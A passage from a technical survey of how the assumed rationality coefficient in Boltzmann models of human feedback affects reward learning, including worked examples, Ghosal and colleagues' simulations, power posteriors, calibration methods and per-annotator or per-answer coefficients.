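The part of the log probability that does not involve the answer then still has the same average for every w of length 1, because the questions are distributed the same way in every direction. For every question with a component at right angles to w\*, an equally likely question has the opposite component and the same gap. These components cancel, so on average the answers pull the estimate directly towards w\*.

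If the questions are evenly spread, the posterior concentrates around the true direction for any positive β̂, given enough data. As with Plan and Vershynin's method, this holds even if the person does not follow the Boltzmann model exactly. But a learner that chooses its own questions usually does not spread them evenly, and then it loses this guarantee.

### Where the argument fails

These guarantees describe the posterior after a great deal of data, but many systems act after a few answers. When the designers fix the length of the weights or list the candidate rewards, β̂ sets the width of the posterior early on. Even a list with several scales only partly protects against a wrong β̂. With the four candidates described above and β̂ = 5, the learner assigns an 86.2% probability to A being better after a single choice of A, although that choice would justify only 73.1% if the person had β\*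 = 1 and a gap of 1.

That learner corrects itself quickly. After seven answers of A and three of B, the odds are about 7,600 to 1 that A is better by 0.2 rather than 1. If β̂ is too low, the correction takes longer. With β̂ = 0.2 and candidate gaps of 1 and 5, the gap of 5 fits the person's behaviour, but the same ten answers favour it by only about 1.6 to 1.

A prior that favours a particular scale can make β̂ change the ranking itself. Suppose a person compares two options, D and E, with the same reference option. D wins 73 comparisons out of 100, and E wins 8 out of 10. The prior for each reward, relative to the reference, is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable rewards are then:

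| β̂ | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 2.32 | 0.55 |

The learner ranks D slightly above E with β̂ = 1, but ranks E above D with β̂ = 5. A prior standard deviation of 1 for the reward implies a standard deviation of β̂ for the log odds of a choice. A high β̂ therefore weakens the prior, and the learner mostly follows the raw win rates. A low β̂ strengthens the prior, which pulls both estimates towards zero and affects E more because E has fewer comparisons. The ranking would not change if the designers rescaled the prior along with β̂, but they cannot do this freely when the prior contains real information about the size of the rewards.

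Pooling feedback of unequal reliability causes an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose a household robot learns from comparisons how much a person dislikes noise, and from demonstrations how much they dislike spills. The true penalties are 1 for noise and 3 for a spill. The person has a rationality coefficient of 1 in comparisons but only 0.2 in demonstrations, because the controls are awkward. A learner that uses β̂ = 1 for both infers penalties of 1 and 0.6, so the robot will accept a spill to avoid a noise, losing 2 units of true reward each time. Changing the shared β̂ rescales both penalties but leaves their ratio wrong. Skalse and Abate's result on the full ranking does not cover this case, because it requires one coefficient across all situations.

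A free scale also fails to protect a system that compares the learned reward with a fixed amount. Suppose that acting has a fixed penalty of 0.5 in true reward units, so the system acts only if it expects to gain more than that. With β\* = 1 and β̂ = 5, an action with a true gain of 1 appears to gain 0.2, so the system doesn't take it and forgoes a net gain of 0.5. With β̂ = 0.2, an action with a true gain of 0.2 appears to gain 1, so the system takes it at a net loss of 0.3. The designers need to know the scale of the inferred reward to set such a threshold correctly. They can find it by watching the person choose between options with known rewards.

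## The case for assuming people are noisier than they seem

When designers fix the scale of rewards in advance, a wrong β̂ can lead to bad decisions, especially when feedback is scarce. Ghosal and colleagues (AAAI 2023) advise designers who cannot estimate the coefficient accurately to err on the low side. They argue that a low β̂ protects the learner from a noisy person's mistakes and does little harm if the person turns out to be reliable.

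### The simulations

Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect of β̂ in gridworlds, 10-by-10 boards where an agent moves from tile to tile towards a goal in one corner. Each tile has one of four colours, and the reward function assigns a number to each colour. The four numbers form a vector of length 1, and the learner considers 1,000 such vectors. A simulated person gives five pieces of feedback, all of the same kind: demonstrations, comparisons or decisions about when to stop the agent. The simulation picks the questions at random, so it doesn't test how assumed noise affects which questions are chosen, which Sloman and colleagues study.

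The learner averages the candidate rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and follows the best policy for that average. Its score is a normalised regret:

regret = 1 - (R_learned - R_random) / (R_best - R_random)

The three terms are the true rewards earned by the learned policy, a random policy and the best policy. A regret of 0 means the learned policy did as well as the best policy, and 1 means it did no better than the random one.

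One learner used the default β̂ = 1, one used β\*, and one used a value fitted to 20 earlier pieces of feedback about known rewards. The average error of the fitted values was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for stopping decisions, and the fitted learner did about as well as the one with β\*. The default learner did much worse when people were very noisy, because β̂ = 1 was then too high. When β̂ = 1 was too low, its regret stayed close to that of the other two.

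Ghosal and colleagues found similar results with simulated biased demonstrators. When the demonstrators gave too little weight to later rewards, lowering the default coefficient from 1 to 0.5 brought the default learner's regret closer to the fitted learner's, and raising it to 5 increased the regret. When the demonstrators were both short-sighted and overly drawn to extreme rewards, the default learner had a regret of 0.37, compared with 0.11 for the fitted learner and 0.05 for one that knew the biases exactly. The standard errors were about 0.1.

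Regret depends on the average reward but not on how widely the posterior spreads around it. In the two-reward example, the learner takes the favoured option for any positive β̂, so regret would be the same for β̂ = 0.2 and β̂ = 5. Ghosal and colleagues also measured the squared distance between the average reward and the true one, and the default did worse on this measure when it underestimated β\*. Their explanation is that adding a constant to a reward can change its numbers without changing the resulting behaviour. The flat posterior may also contribute, because the average of widely scattered reward vectors is short, and shortening a reward vector does not change the best route.

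The simulations do not measure calibration, such as whether the rewards given 90% of the posterior include the true one 90% of the time. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) measures something similar by grouping a reward model's predictions into ten bins by predicted probability and comparing the probabilities in each bin with how often the predictions were right. Repeating this for several values of β̂ would test the advice more directly. The simulations also always use five pieces of feedback, so they do not show how many extra questions a low β̂ would require.

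### Does a perfect chooser's true reward always fit best?

Ghosal and colleagues support their advice with three propositions. According to one, if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a maximum likelihood estimate for any β̂ of zero or more. If so, no other reward would explain the person's choices better, and underestimating a reliable person's rationality would be fairly safe.

The printed proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which differs between rewards. Suppose A is better than B by 0.1 under the true reward and by 1 under a rival reward. A perfect chooser picks A, and the two rewards give that choice these probabilities:

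| β̂ | True reward (gap 0.1) | Rival reward (gap 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 99.3% |

The rival reward fits better than the true reward at every positive, finite β̂. At β̂ = 0, both give the correct choice a probability of 50%, and as β̂ goes to infinity, both probabilities approach 100%. If the learner may rescale rewards freely, the true reward never has the highest likelihood at a positive, finite β̂, because doubling it makes every correct choice more probable. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) notes that no set of axioms behind the Boltzmann formula determines β, so the axioms can't determine the reward scale either.

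The proposition fails even if the reward vector has a fixed length. Suppose the true weights on two features are (0.1, 0.995), a rival reward has weights (1, 0), and the learner initially considers both equally likely. It is offered one unit of the first feature in exchange for 1.2 units of the second. This trade is worth -1.09 under the true reward and 1 under the rival, so the learner rightly refuses. It then asks the person to choose between two options that differ by one unit of the first feature, and the person correctly picks the one with more. With β̂ = 1, the learner's belief in the rival rises to 58.2%, and it now accepts the trade. A learner that knew the person always chose the better option would still refuse, because the person would give the same answer under either reward and the learner would have learned nothing from it.

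With many evenly spread comparisons and weights of fixed length, the answers favour the true direction on average for any positive β̂, but a low β̂ still wastes information. The advice to assume people are noisier than they seem also matters most when data are scarce. In the linear example, a β̂ close to zero does less harm than a very high one for a person with β\* = 1, but more harm for a person with β\* = 10. When β\* = 10, the error in the estimated direction rises only about 18% above its minimum as β̂ approaches infinity, far less than it does as β̂ approaches zero. Whether it is safer to set β̂ too low or too high therefore depends on how reliable the person is, even when the learner only needs a good estimate.

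### Confidence and the effect of a mistake

According to another proposition, the learner becomes more confident as β̂ rises. As noted earlier, the proposition has exceptions and its proof is incomplete. Even where it holds, the added confidence can be justified. For example, if β\* = 5, a learner with β̂ = 5 should be more certain than one with β̂ = 1.

The remaining proposition concerns mistakes. If the person picks an option that is worse than the best one by some shortfall, then

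P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(-β̂ × shortfall)

The proof keeps only the best option in the denominator, which can only increase the probability, so the bound is correct. It also shows why a high β̂ can be dangerous. With β̂ = 5 and a shortfall of 1, the mistake has a probability of less than 0.7% under the true reward.

The posterior, however, depends on how probable the mistake is under the true reward compared with its rivals. Suppose A is better by 1 under the true reward and the person mistakenly picks B. If the only rival favours B by 1, a learner with β̂ = 5 lowers the true reward's probability from 50% to 0.7%. If the only rival favours A by 2, the same mistake raises that probability from 50% to 99.3%, because the mistake is even less probable under the rival. Ghosal and colleagues' candidate rewards cover all directions, so for nearly every question some favour the wrong answer.

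### Which error costs more

A short calculation shows that either error can lead to worse choices. Suppose the learner in the two-reward example starts out 90% confident in the first reward, and that such beliefs are right 90% of the time. It asks one question and then takes the option that looks better.

If β\* = 1 and the person picks B, the learner should still take A, but with β̂ = 5 it gives the single answer too much weight and takes B. Averaged over all cases, this mistake reduces reward by 0.17 of the reward gap. A learner with β̂ = 0.2 takes A and loses no reward.

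If β\* = 5, a learner should switch from A to B when the answer is B. Learners with β̂ = 1 or β̂ = 0.2 still take A and lose 0.09 on average, while one with β̂ = 25 takes B and loses nothing. In this example, overestimating β\* causes almost twice as large a loss as underestimating it, but a different prior could reverse the order.

Uncertainty about β\* is a stronger reason to choose a low β̂. Suppose half of all people have a coefficient of 0.2 and half have 5, and the learner cannot tell them apart. A single answer is right 77.2% of the time on average, which corresponds to β̂ = 1.2, less than half the average coefficient of 2.6. If one person answers A twice, the correct odds in favor of A are about 6.4 to 1, which corresponds to β̂ = 0.92.

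The value is below the average because accuracy rises more slowly as β increases. Raising β from 0.2 to 2.6 makes a person right much more often, but raising it from 2.6 to 5 adds little. Unreliable people therefore lower the average accuracy more than reliable people raise it. This supports setting β̂ below the average coefficient, but not close to zero.

### Underestimating what a person can do

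Ghosal and colleagues take their measure of confidence from a study of a related error. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) study what happens when a robot misjudges which demonstrations a person is able to give. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The controls are so awkward that the person's best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. If the robot assumes the person could have kept the cup level, it infers that they wanted to spill the coffee.

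Their analysis assumes that the person always picks the best demonstration they can give. They compare the entropy of the robot's posterior with that of an ideal learner that knows exactly which demonstrations are possible. A robot that includes impossible demonstrations rules out at least as many rewards as the ideal learner, and one that leaves out possible demonstrations rules out at most as many. If all rewards are equally probable beforehand, the first robot's posterior therefore has entropy no higher than the ideal learner's, and the second robot's has entropy no lower.

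At worst, a robot that overestimates the person can become certain of a wrong reward, while one that underestimates them can end up considering only the demonstration it saw. That demonstration is then the best available under every reward, so the robot learns nothing, just as it would with β̂ = 0.

The analogy with β̂ has limits. In the coffee example, the robot favours the wrong reward for every positive β, so lowering β̂ only slows the error. More demonstrations reinforce the error because the person spills coffee each time. But in the two-reward example, more answers eventually correct a learner whose β̂ is too high.

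Jonnavittula and Losey also show that waiting for the person to reveal their limits is slow. If someone with β = 5 can tilt the cup or turn it over, and turning it over has a reward 1 lower, there is at most a 29% chance that they will turn it over even once in 50 demonstrations. Their method instead generates alternatives by adding small errors to the person's demonstration, or by finding similar movements that need fewer or steadier joystick inputs.

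In a test of the method, ten students used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks. The method recovered the reward more accurately and with less regret than standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which treats every demonstration as possible. It also outperformed a method that used only the small random errors. Both methods underestimated what people could do, so the improvement came from choosing better alternatives as well as from caution.

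### Raising the likelihood to a power

A related remedy is the learning rate, the power to which some statisticians raise the likelihood when they distrust a model. With a learning rate η, usually between 0 and 1, Bayes' rule becomes

P(r | choices) is proportional to P(choices | r)^η × P(r)

Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and setting η = 0 leaves the posterior equal to the prior. *Diagnosing model misspecification and performing generalized Bayes' updates via probabilistic classifiers* (2019) describes the purpose as avoiding overconfident convergence to a poor model.

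*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which this works well. About half the data points lie exactly at (0, 0), and the rest are scattered around a flat line at zero, but the model wrongly assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. With 100 points and polynomials of up to degree 50, ordinary Bayesian inference fits an overly complicated curve, although the flat line is one of the options. The paper's method, SafeBayes, chose η of about 0.4 and predicted well. The exact points caused the trouble, even though they lie on the correct line. Preference data might have a similar problem if people are much more reliable on some questions than the Boltzmann formula allows.

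The best η depends on the true source of the data. SafeBayes tries several values and, for each one, tests how well rewards or curves drawn from the posterior predict the next observation. Grünwald and van Ommen first considered treating η as one more unknown in Bayes' rule, but in their experiments this did not lower η nearly enough. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) also argues that η should be chosen by an outside criterion, such as prediction error on test data.

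Calibration is another possible criterion. *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) explains that a higher η makes the posterior narrower, so its 95% region contains the truth less often. A statistician can therefore adjust η until the region contains the truth about 95% of the time. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* found that this approach tended to give better coverage than its competitors, although in some examples the model was too wrong for any method to fix.

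### When a power is the same as a lower coefficient

For a choice between two options, the penalty formula from the earlier section shows how the two remedies differ. Raising the likelihood to the power η gives

η × β̂ × shortfall + η × log(1 + exp(-β̂ × size of gap))

while replacing β̂ with η × β̂ gives

η × β̂ × shortfall + log(1 + exp(-η × β̂ × size of gap))

The shortfall has the same weight in both, and only the terms that depend on the gap's size differ. These terms do not affect the posterior if, on each question, all the candidate rewards have gaps of the same size, as in the two-reward example.

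The two remedies give different posteriors when the candidates disagree about the size of a gap. Suppose A is truly better by 1, a rival reward makes it better by only 0.1, and the two start out equally likely. A person with β\* = 1 gives 73 As and 27 Bs in 100 answers:

| Learner | Odds after 100 answers |
|---|---|
| β̂ = 5 | over 10^32 to 1 for the rival |
| β̂ = 5 with η = 0.2 | about 3 million to 1 for the rival |
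| β̂ = 1 | about 6,700 to 1 for the true reward |

Raising the likelihood to a power below 1 makes the learner less certain of the wrong reward but does not change which reward it favours. With β̂ = 5, the model predicts almost no Bs under the true reward. Lowering β̂ changes that prediction, whereas weakening all the evidence equally does not.

The difference is smaller in the linear example from the earlier section. With β̂ = 5, β\* = 1 and 1,000 comparisons, a power of about 0.16 widens the posterior enough to make its 95% interval accurate. The typical error of the estimate remains 4.5°, compared with 4.0° for a learner with β̂ = 1.

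When answers are not independent, raising the likelihood to a power η is a better remedy than lowering β̂. If a data set contains five copies of every answer, setting η = 0.2 restores the correct posterior whatever the candidate rewards are. Dividing β̂ by five does so only if the reward gaps between options are all the same size.

*Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (2022) raises the likelihood to a power of at most one half in learning algorithms that also cover preferences, and describes the result as a slower version of the posterior. According to *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024), a power below 1 can make inference more robust when there is little or moderate data, but the choice of power matters less for prediction when there is a lot of data. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a proof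 that, for bounded powers, the predictions converge to those of the maximum likelihood estimate.

A flatter posterior is not always the best correction for a wrong model. *Priors Matter* (2025) studies programs that learn the value of actions from the rewards they receive, not from people's choices. The programs performed better when their posteriors were sharper than Bayes' rule prescribes, even on a task that rewards exploration. The paper suggests that wrong priors and wrong likelihoods may explain this, and these could also affect reward learning.

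### Lowering the coefficient for suspect answers only

A low β̂ for every answer also weakens the reliable ones. Horter and colleagues instead lower the coefficient only for comparisons that seem biased. A language model estimates the probability D that the person's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the coefficient for that comparison becomes

β̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(-k × (θ - D)))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply the coefficient drops around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, an answer with D = 0.1 gets a coefficient of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

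If three out of four people give the biased answer, lowering β̂ only for the biased answers can let the minority outweigh them, whereas lowering it for everyone leaves the majority in place. In the experiments, models trained with selective lowering were less likely to prefer biased answers, even when most of the training labels were biased. However, the designers need some answers known to be correct so that they can choose k and θ and correct the detector when its signal is reversed for a particular bias.

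### Recent evidence on the asymmetry

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues tested the effects of setting the coefficient too high and too low. They simulated gridworld demonstrators with four coefficients, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, and trained a learner with each of the four values of β̂ on each demonstrator. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. The score compared the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner gave to the best action.

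With few demonstrations, learners did best when β̂ was below the true coefficient. With more demonstrations, it mattered more that β̂ matched the true coefficient. Overall, a slight underestimate seemed better than an overestimate, which supports the advice of Ghosal and colleagues.

If the prior and the model are right and the calculation is exact, no β̂ can achieve a lower average regret than the true value, so it is surprising that an underestimate could do better. Bajgar and colleagues approximate the posterior, so a low β̂ may have compensated for approximation errors. The score may also partly explain the result, since it measures neither regret nor the calibration of the posterior.

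A learner may also underestimate β without anyone intending this as a precaution. In the simulations of *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), simulated people answer with β\* = 20 while the learner keeps β̂ = 1. The experiment tests no other value of β̂, so it does not show whether overestimating would have been worse.

When the size of the rewards matters, underestimating can be the more expensive error. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts a method from auctions in which people's payments depend on how much each outcome is worth to them. The learner estimates the product of the coefficient and the reward, then divides by β̂ to recover the reward. Even with unlimited data, the relative error in every reward gap is

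|β̂ - β\*| / β̂

With β\* = 1, the error is 80% for β̂ = 5 but 400% for β̂ = 0.2. The error from an overestimate cannot exceed 100%, while the error from an underestimate has no limit. The factor in the loss bound of Villin and colleagues, described in the previous section, is also larger for underestimates, at about 0.012 when β̂ is 10% too low and 0.008 when it is 10% too high.

### How low is too low

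At β̂ = 0, every answer is equally probable under every reward, so the learner learns nothing. At small positive values, it learns slowly. In the two-reward example, the learner needs a lead of 3 to be 95% sure when β̂ = 1, 15 when β̂ = 0.2, and 59 when β̂ = 0.05.

Raising the likelihood to a power has the same problem. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) fits a model of the senses of a word. A power of 0.6 worked better than the ordinary 1, but the model collapsed at 0.3.

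The underestimate therefore needs a lower limit. The analysis of the auction method assumes that β̂ is at least half the true coefficient. Designers who do not know the true coefficient can use the lowest value they consider plausible. If they believe that β\* lies between 0.5 and 2, and that mistakes are random, β̂ = 0.5 allows for the noisiest person they expect. A lower value would slow learning without protecting against anything they consider possible.

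## The case for estimating the coefficient

Designers who set β̂ to the lowest plausible value lose information whenever the person is reliable. They can avoid that loss by measuring how reliably the person chooses, which Ghosal and colleagues recommend over any default. They can watch the person act on a reward that the designers already know, or let the learner infer β together with the reward. They can also use different coefficients for different people or different answers.

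### Calibration on a known reward

When the designers know the reward, β is the only unknown in the Boltzmann formula. Ghosal and colleagues show the person a reward function r′, ask for feedback that follows it, and pick the coefficient that makes this feedback most probable. For a single choice c, that means

β̂ = the β that maximises β × r′(c) - log[sum of exp(β × r′(c′)) over every option c′]

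With several pieces of feedback, the learner adds up these expressions and maximises the sum. Ghosal and colleagues use four randomly chosen calibration rewards and ask for five responses to each.

If every calibration question is a comparison with a gap of 1, a person who gets k out of n right has β̂ = log(k / (n - k)). For example, 15 right answers out of 20 give β̂ = log 3, or about 1.10.

After 20 such comparisons, the standard error of β̂ is about 0.5 for a person with β\* = 1, or half the true value. Very small and very large gaps give little information about β\*, because people mostly guess when gaps are very small and almost never slip when they are very large. The most informative gap is about 2.4/β\*, at which the person is right 92% of the time. Even at that gap, the standard error after 20 comparisons is about a third of β\*. Ghosal and colleagues report an average error of 0.06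 for comparisons, which is much smaller than this would allow at β\* = 1. Their average may include many very noisy simulated people, or let errors in opposite directions cancel. Demonstrations can give better estimates, since each one contains many choices.

If a person gets every answer right, the likelihood keeps rising with β and has no finite maximum, so the learner would treat all later answers as hard constraints. With gaps of 3, a person with β\* = 1 has a 38% chance of getting all 20 answers right. Designers can prevent this problem by using gaps of several sizes, or by starting with a prior that makes very high coefficients unlikely.

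### A study of seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also tested calibration on seven people, aged 21 to 58, in the same kind of gridworld they used in their simulations. The screen showed how many points each colour was worth. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions.

The demonstrations were deliberately difficult. The game ran at six steps per second, and if the person pressed no key, the agent kept sliding in its last direction. For the comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see both paths and a count of the steps spent on each colour.

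To test each reward function, the researchers fitted β̂ to the person's feedback on the other four. This gave 35 tests. With demonstrations, the fitted value led to better results than β̂ = 1 (p = 0.02). The benefit was larger when the learner could also choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). With comparisons, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34). People answered comparisons almost perfectly, so β̂ = 1 was probably too low. This result fits the claim that underestimating a reliable person's rationality does little harm.

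The study is small, and the 35 tests are not independent because each person contributed five. If the statistical test treated them as independent, the p-values overstate the evidence. Everyone also finished all 25 demonstrations before starting the comparisons, so practice may explain some of the difference in accuracy. The study compared fitting only with β̂ = 1, so we can't tell whether a lower default would have worked as well.

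Calibration also assumes that people follow a table of points as reliably as they express their own wishes. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that getting a person to adopt a known reward can be difficult, but they cite a driving simulator study in which this kind of calibration worked.

### Averaging over possible coefficients

A learner can also do without a known reward. It starts with a prior over β as well as over rewards, and it averages over every coefficient that remains plausible:

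P(r | choices) is proportional to P(r) × [sum of P(β) × P(choices | r, β) over every β]

In the two-reward example, suppose the learner gives equal weight to coefficients of 0.2, 1 and 5. After one answer of A, its belief in the first reward is the average of 55.0%, 73.1% and 99.3%, which is 75.8%. That answer tells it nothing about β, because A and B were equally likely beforehand whatever the coefficient. Later answers do:

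| Answers | Belief with β̂ = 5 | Belief with β̂ = 1 | Belief when averaging | Weight on β = 5 when averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.3% | 73.1% | 75.8% | 33% |
| A, A | 99.995% | 88.1% | 86.9% | 47% |
| A, B, A | 99.3% | 73.1% | 63.5% | 1.5% |
| 51 As and 50 Bs | 99.3% | 73.1% | 55.0% | almost 0% |

Unlike a learner with a fixed β̂, the averaging learner takes the near-even record as a sign that the person is very noisy and lowers its confidence.

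Estimating the coefficient works only if the prior includes a value close to the right one. Suppose a person answers at random and gives 54 As and 46 Bs. With the three coefficients above, the learner assigns 83% probability to the first reward. If the designers add the correct value, β = 0, and give all four equal weight, that probability falls to 65%.

The prior also affects calibration. A belief of 75.8% after one answer is accurate on average if a third of people have each coefficient, but for a person with β\* = 1, the favoured reward is right only 73.1% of the time.

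Calibration data can improve the prior. If the person got 15 out of 20 right on known gaps of 1, the weights become about 15% on β = 0.2, 85% on β = 1 and almost nothing on β = 5. After one new answer, the learner's belief is 70.3%. If it had used only the fitted value of 1.10, its belief would have been 75.0%, because it would have ignored the possibility that the person is much noisier than the calibration suggests.

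### Repeating a question

Repeated questions give the learner direct evidence about noise. If the reward gap is 1 and the person answers the same question twice independently, the two answers agree 50.5% of the time with β = 0.2, 60.7% with β = 1 and 98.7% with β = 5.

These rates make a large overestimate easy to detect. When β\* = 1, asking roughly three questions twice each is enough, on average, to favour β = 1 over β = 5 by 20 to 1. Favouring β = 1 over β = 0.2 by the same odds takes about 140 repeated questions, because people with either value contradict themselves often.

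Estimating β from the agreement rate requires fixing the scale of the reward, because that rate, like the probability of any single choice, depends only on the product of β and the reward gap between the options.

The answers must also be independent. Suppose a person with β\* = 1 remembers their first answer half the time and repeats it. The agreement rate rises to 80.3%, and the learner infers β̂ = 2.1.

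Repetition also measures consistency rather than accuracy. A person whose bias leads them to pick the worse option three times out of four agrees with themselves 62.5% of the time, and so does a person who picks the better option three times out of four. The learner would therefore assign both a coefficient of about 1.1.

### Inferring the noise and the reward together

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) tested learners that infer the reward without knowing how noisy the answers are. Their simulated people compare candidates for a scarce resource, such as a donated kidney. Each candidate has five features, and the weights on the features add up to one, which fixes the scale. The people answer with a rationality coefficient of β\* = 10.

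Most of the learners in these experiments are given the Boltzmann formula and the value of β\*. In the flexible-noise variants, the learner is given neither. It instead models the noise as a mixture of three normal distributions and infers their positions, widths and proportions along with the weights.

The effect of not knowing the noise depended on which answers people could give. When they had to pick one of the two candidates, the flexible-noise learner learned more slowly than the one that knew the formula. When people could also say they were indifferent or conflicted, and the learner used those replies, the extra uncertainty made almost no difference. Learning also slowed when people could give such replies but the learner discarded them.

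In these simulations, a person is indifferent if the candidates differ too little on the features the person cares about, and conflicted if large differences in opposite directions nearly cancel. The flexible-noise learner treats an "indifferent" reply as proof that the weighted differences are below a known threshold, so the reply narrows down the weights however noisy the other answers are.

Real people may be less precise, and Flanigan and Si warn that people might claim to be undecided just to avoid the effort of choosing. On the other hand, estimating β may usually slow learning less than the forced-choice results suggest, since a mixture of three distributions has many more unknowns than a single coefficient.

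### When no candidate reward explains a correction

A person's feedback can look irrational because the learner's list of rewards leaves out something the person cares about. In *Learning Under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues lower β̂ when this seems to have happened.

Suppose a robot arm's reward model includes only the arm's height above a table and its distance from the person. The person pushes the arm sideways, away from a laptop, and the push happens to raise it slightly. A learner with a fixed β̂ would infer that the person wants the arm higher. But a much gentler push straight up would have raised it by the same amount, so the sideways push makes little sense as a request for more height.

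The robot therefore compares the push with the smallest one that would have changed the known features in the same way. Its estimate is approximately

β̂ = k / (2 × (size of push² - size of smallest push²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. With k = 3, a push of size 1.1 where 1 would have been enough gives β̂ = 7.1, while a push of size 2 gives β̂ = 0.5. In this formula the coefficient multiplies squared effort, so these values are not comparable with those in the two-reward example.

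The robot then uses a relationship fitted to earlier data to convert β̂ into a probability that the correction concerns a feature it knows about. The lower this probability, the less the robot changes its reward weights.

Bobu and colleagues treat apparent irrationality as a sign that the right reward may be missing from the robot's hypotheses. But a clumsy push can look the same as a push that responds to a feature the robot doesn't model. The robot learns little from either, which prevents a false conclusion but also discards any real information in the clumsy push.

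### A coefficient for each person

People who rate language models' answers differ in expertise as well as in care. Daniels-Koch and Freedman addressed this in a 2022 workshop paper, *The expertise problem*. Horter and colleagues cite it as earlier work on how rationality varies with expertise. They also cite later methods that give annotators different coefficients, including one that learns preferences and coefficients together.

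In the two-reward example, suppose an expert with β\* = 5 picks A and two novices with β\* = 0.2 pick B. A learner that uses β̂ = 1 for everyone gives the second reward a probability of 73.1%. A learner that uses the right coefficient for each person gives the first reward a probability of 99.0%.

If everyone has the same preferences, the learner can estimate individual coefficients from how often people agree with one another. At a gap of 1, two people with β\* = 5 agree 98.7% of the time, but each of them agrees with a person with β\* = 0.2 only 54.9% of the time.

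Estimating the coefficient can go wrong when people's preferences differ. A careful person whose preferences match the others' on about half the questions would look as noisy as someone who guesses. The learner would then discount that person's reliable answers because their preferences are unusual.

### A coefficient for each answer

The method of Horter and colleagues goes further and gives each answer its own coefficient, using the formula from the previous section. A language model judge estimates D, the probability that the answer is biased. The formula was steep in their larger experiment, where k = 30 and θ = 0.4. An answer with D = 0.3 received a coefficient of 0.95, while one with D = 0.5 received 0.05, so the method nearly discarded any answer the judge considered biased.

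Horter and colleagues used two existing sets of questions designed to provoke biases. The BRU dataset has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy. The CogBias dataset has about 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases. They left out stereotyping because it is a social rather than a cognitive bias. They turned each case into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one, then simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

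A language model trained using a reward model fitted to these labels gave the correct answer on CogBias 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. When β̂ was set to 1 for every label, the trained model was correct only 1.8% of the time. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly, as did random values.

Selective lowering also helped with other proportions of biased labels:

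| Biased labels per correct label | Correct with β̂ = 1 | Correct with a coefficient for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On BRU, the method reached 49.2%, compared with about 10% for fixed coefficients. It was 8.3 percentage points better than the untrained model, but with only 21 test questions, this difference was not statistically significant.

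The judge has to assess the chosen answer as well as the question. In a separate BRU experiment, lowering β̂ according to the answer gave 54.6% accuracy. Lowering it based only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias gave 9.4%, slightly below the 9.9% with β̂ = 1. When a question misleads most people, the few who answer it correctly provide the most useful labels, and a method based only on the question discards their labels along with the rest.

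The results depend heavily on the judge. On CogBias, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time. For the four biases that it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. The judge adds information that the annotators' choices don't contain, namely which answers are wrong.

All the annotators were simulated, so the experiments don't test whether the judge can recognise bias in real people's choices. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrides what people explicitly say they prefer. They defend the method only for errors that psychologists have documented in long-running experiments.

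### Fitting one coefficient to biased people

Ghosal and colleagues tested when a fitted β̂ helps with biased people by simulating demonstrations from people with myopia, an extremal bias or optimism. People with an extremal bias focus on the most intense reward along the way instead of the total. Optimists overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists overestimate the chance of bad ones.

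In each case, the simulated person follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, but applies it to a distorted estimate of each action's value. Their choices therefore don't fit the Boltzmann model under the true reward at any positive β.

Fitting β̂ instead of fixing it at 1 reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias but made no difference for optimism. Even where fitting helped, a learner that knew the exact bias often did much better.

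To look for reasons, the researchers fitted β̂ with unlimited simulated data. For myopic people, the best coefficient was about the same across reward functions, so a value measured on a calibration reward could carry over to an unknown one. It varied more for optimistic people. When optimism or pessimism was strong, no combination of reward and coefficient reproduced the behaviour well.

A close fit to behaviour was not enough to identify the reward either. When people gave almost no weight to the future, Boltzmann models matched their behaviour closely, but about equally well for every candidate reward, so the learner could not tell what these people wanted.

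The effect of a bias also depends on the kind of feedback. Misjudging the chance of good outcomes affects how a person plans a demonstration, but it shouldn't affect how they compare two completed paths. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated myopia in other kinds of feedback, fitting β̂ helped substantially with comparisons but made little difference to decisions about when to stop the agent. A designer who suspects a particular bias may therefore gain more from changing the kind of feedback than from adjusting β̂.

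Flanigan and Si show how much a wrong model can matter even when β̂ is correct. Their simulated people follow the Boltzmann model with β\* = 10 when they have a clear preference, but use another rule when they are undecided. The learner knows β\* but not the other rule. The table gives the resulting regret as a share of the available range of reward:

| Rule when undecided | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
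|---|---|---|
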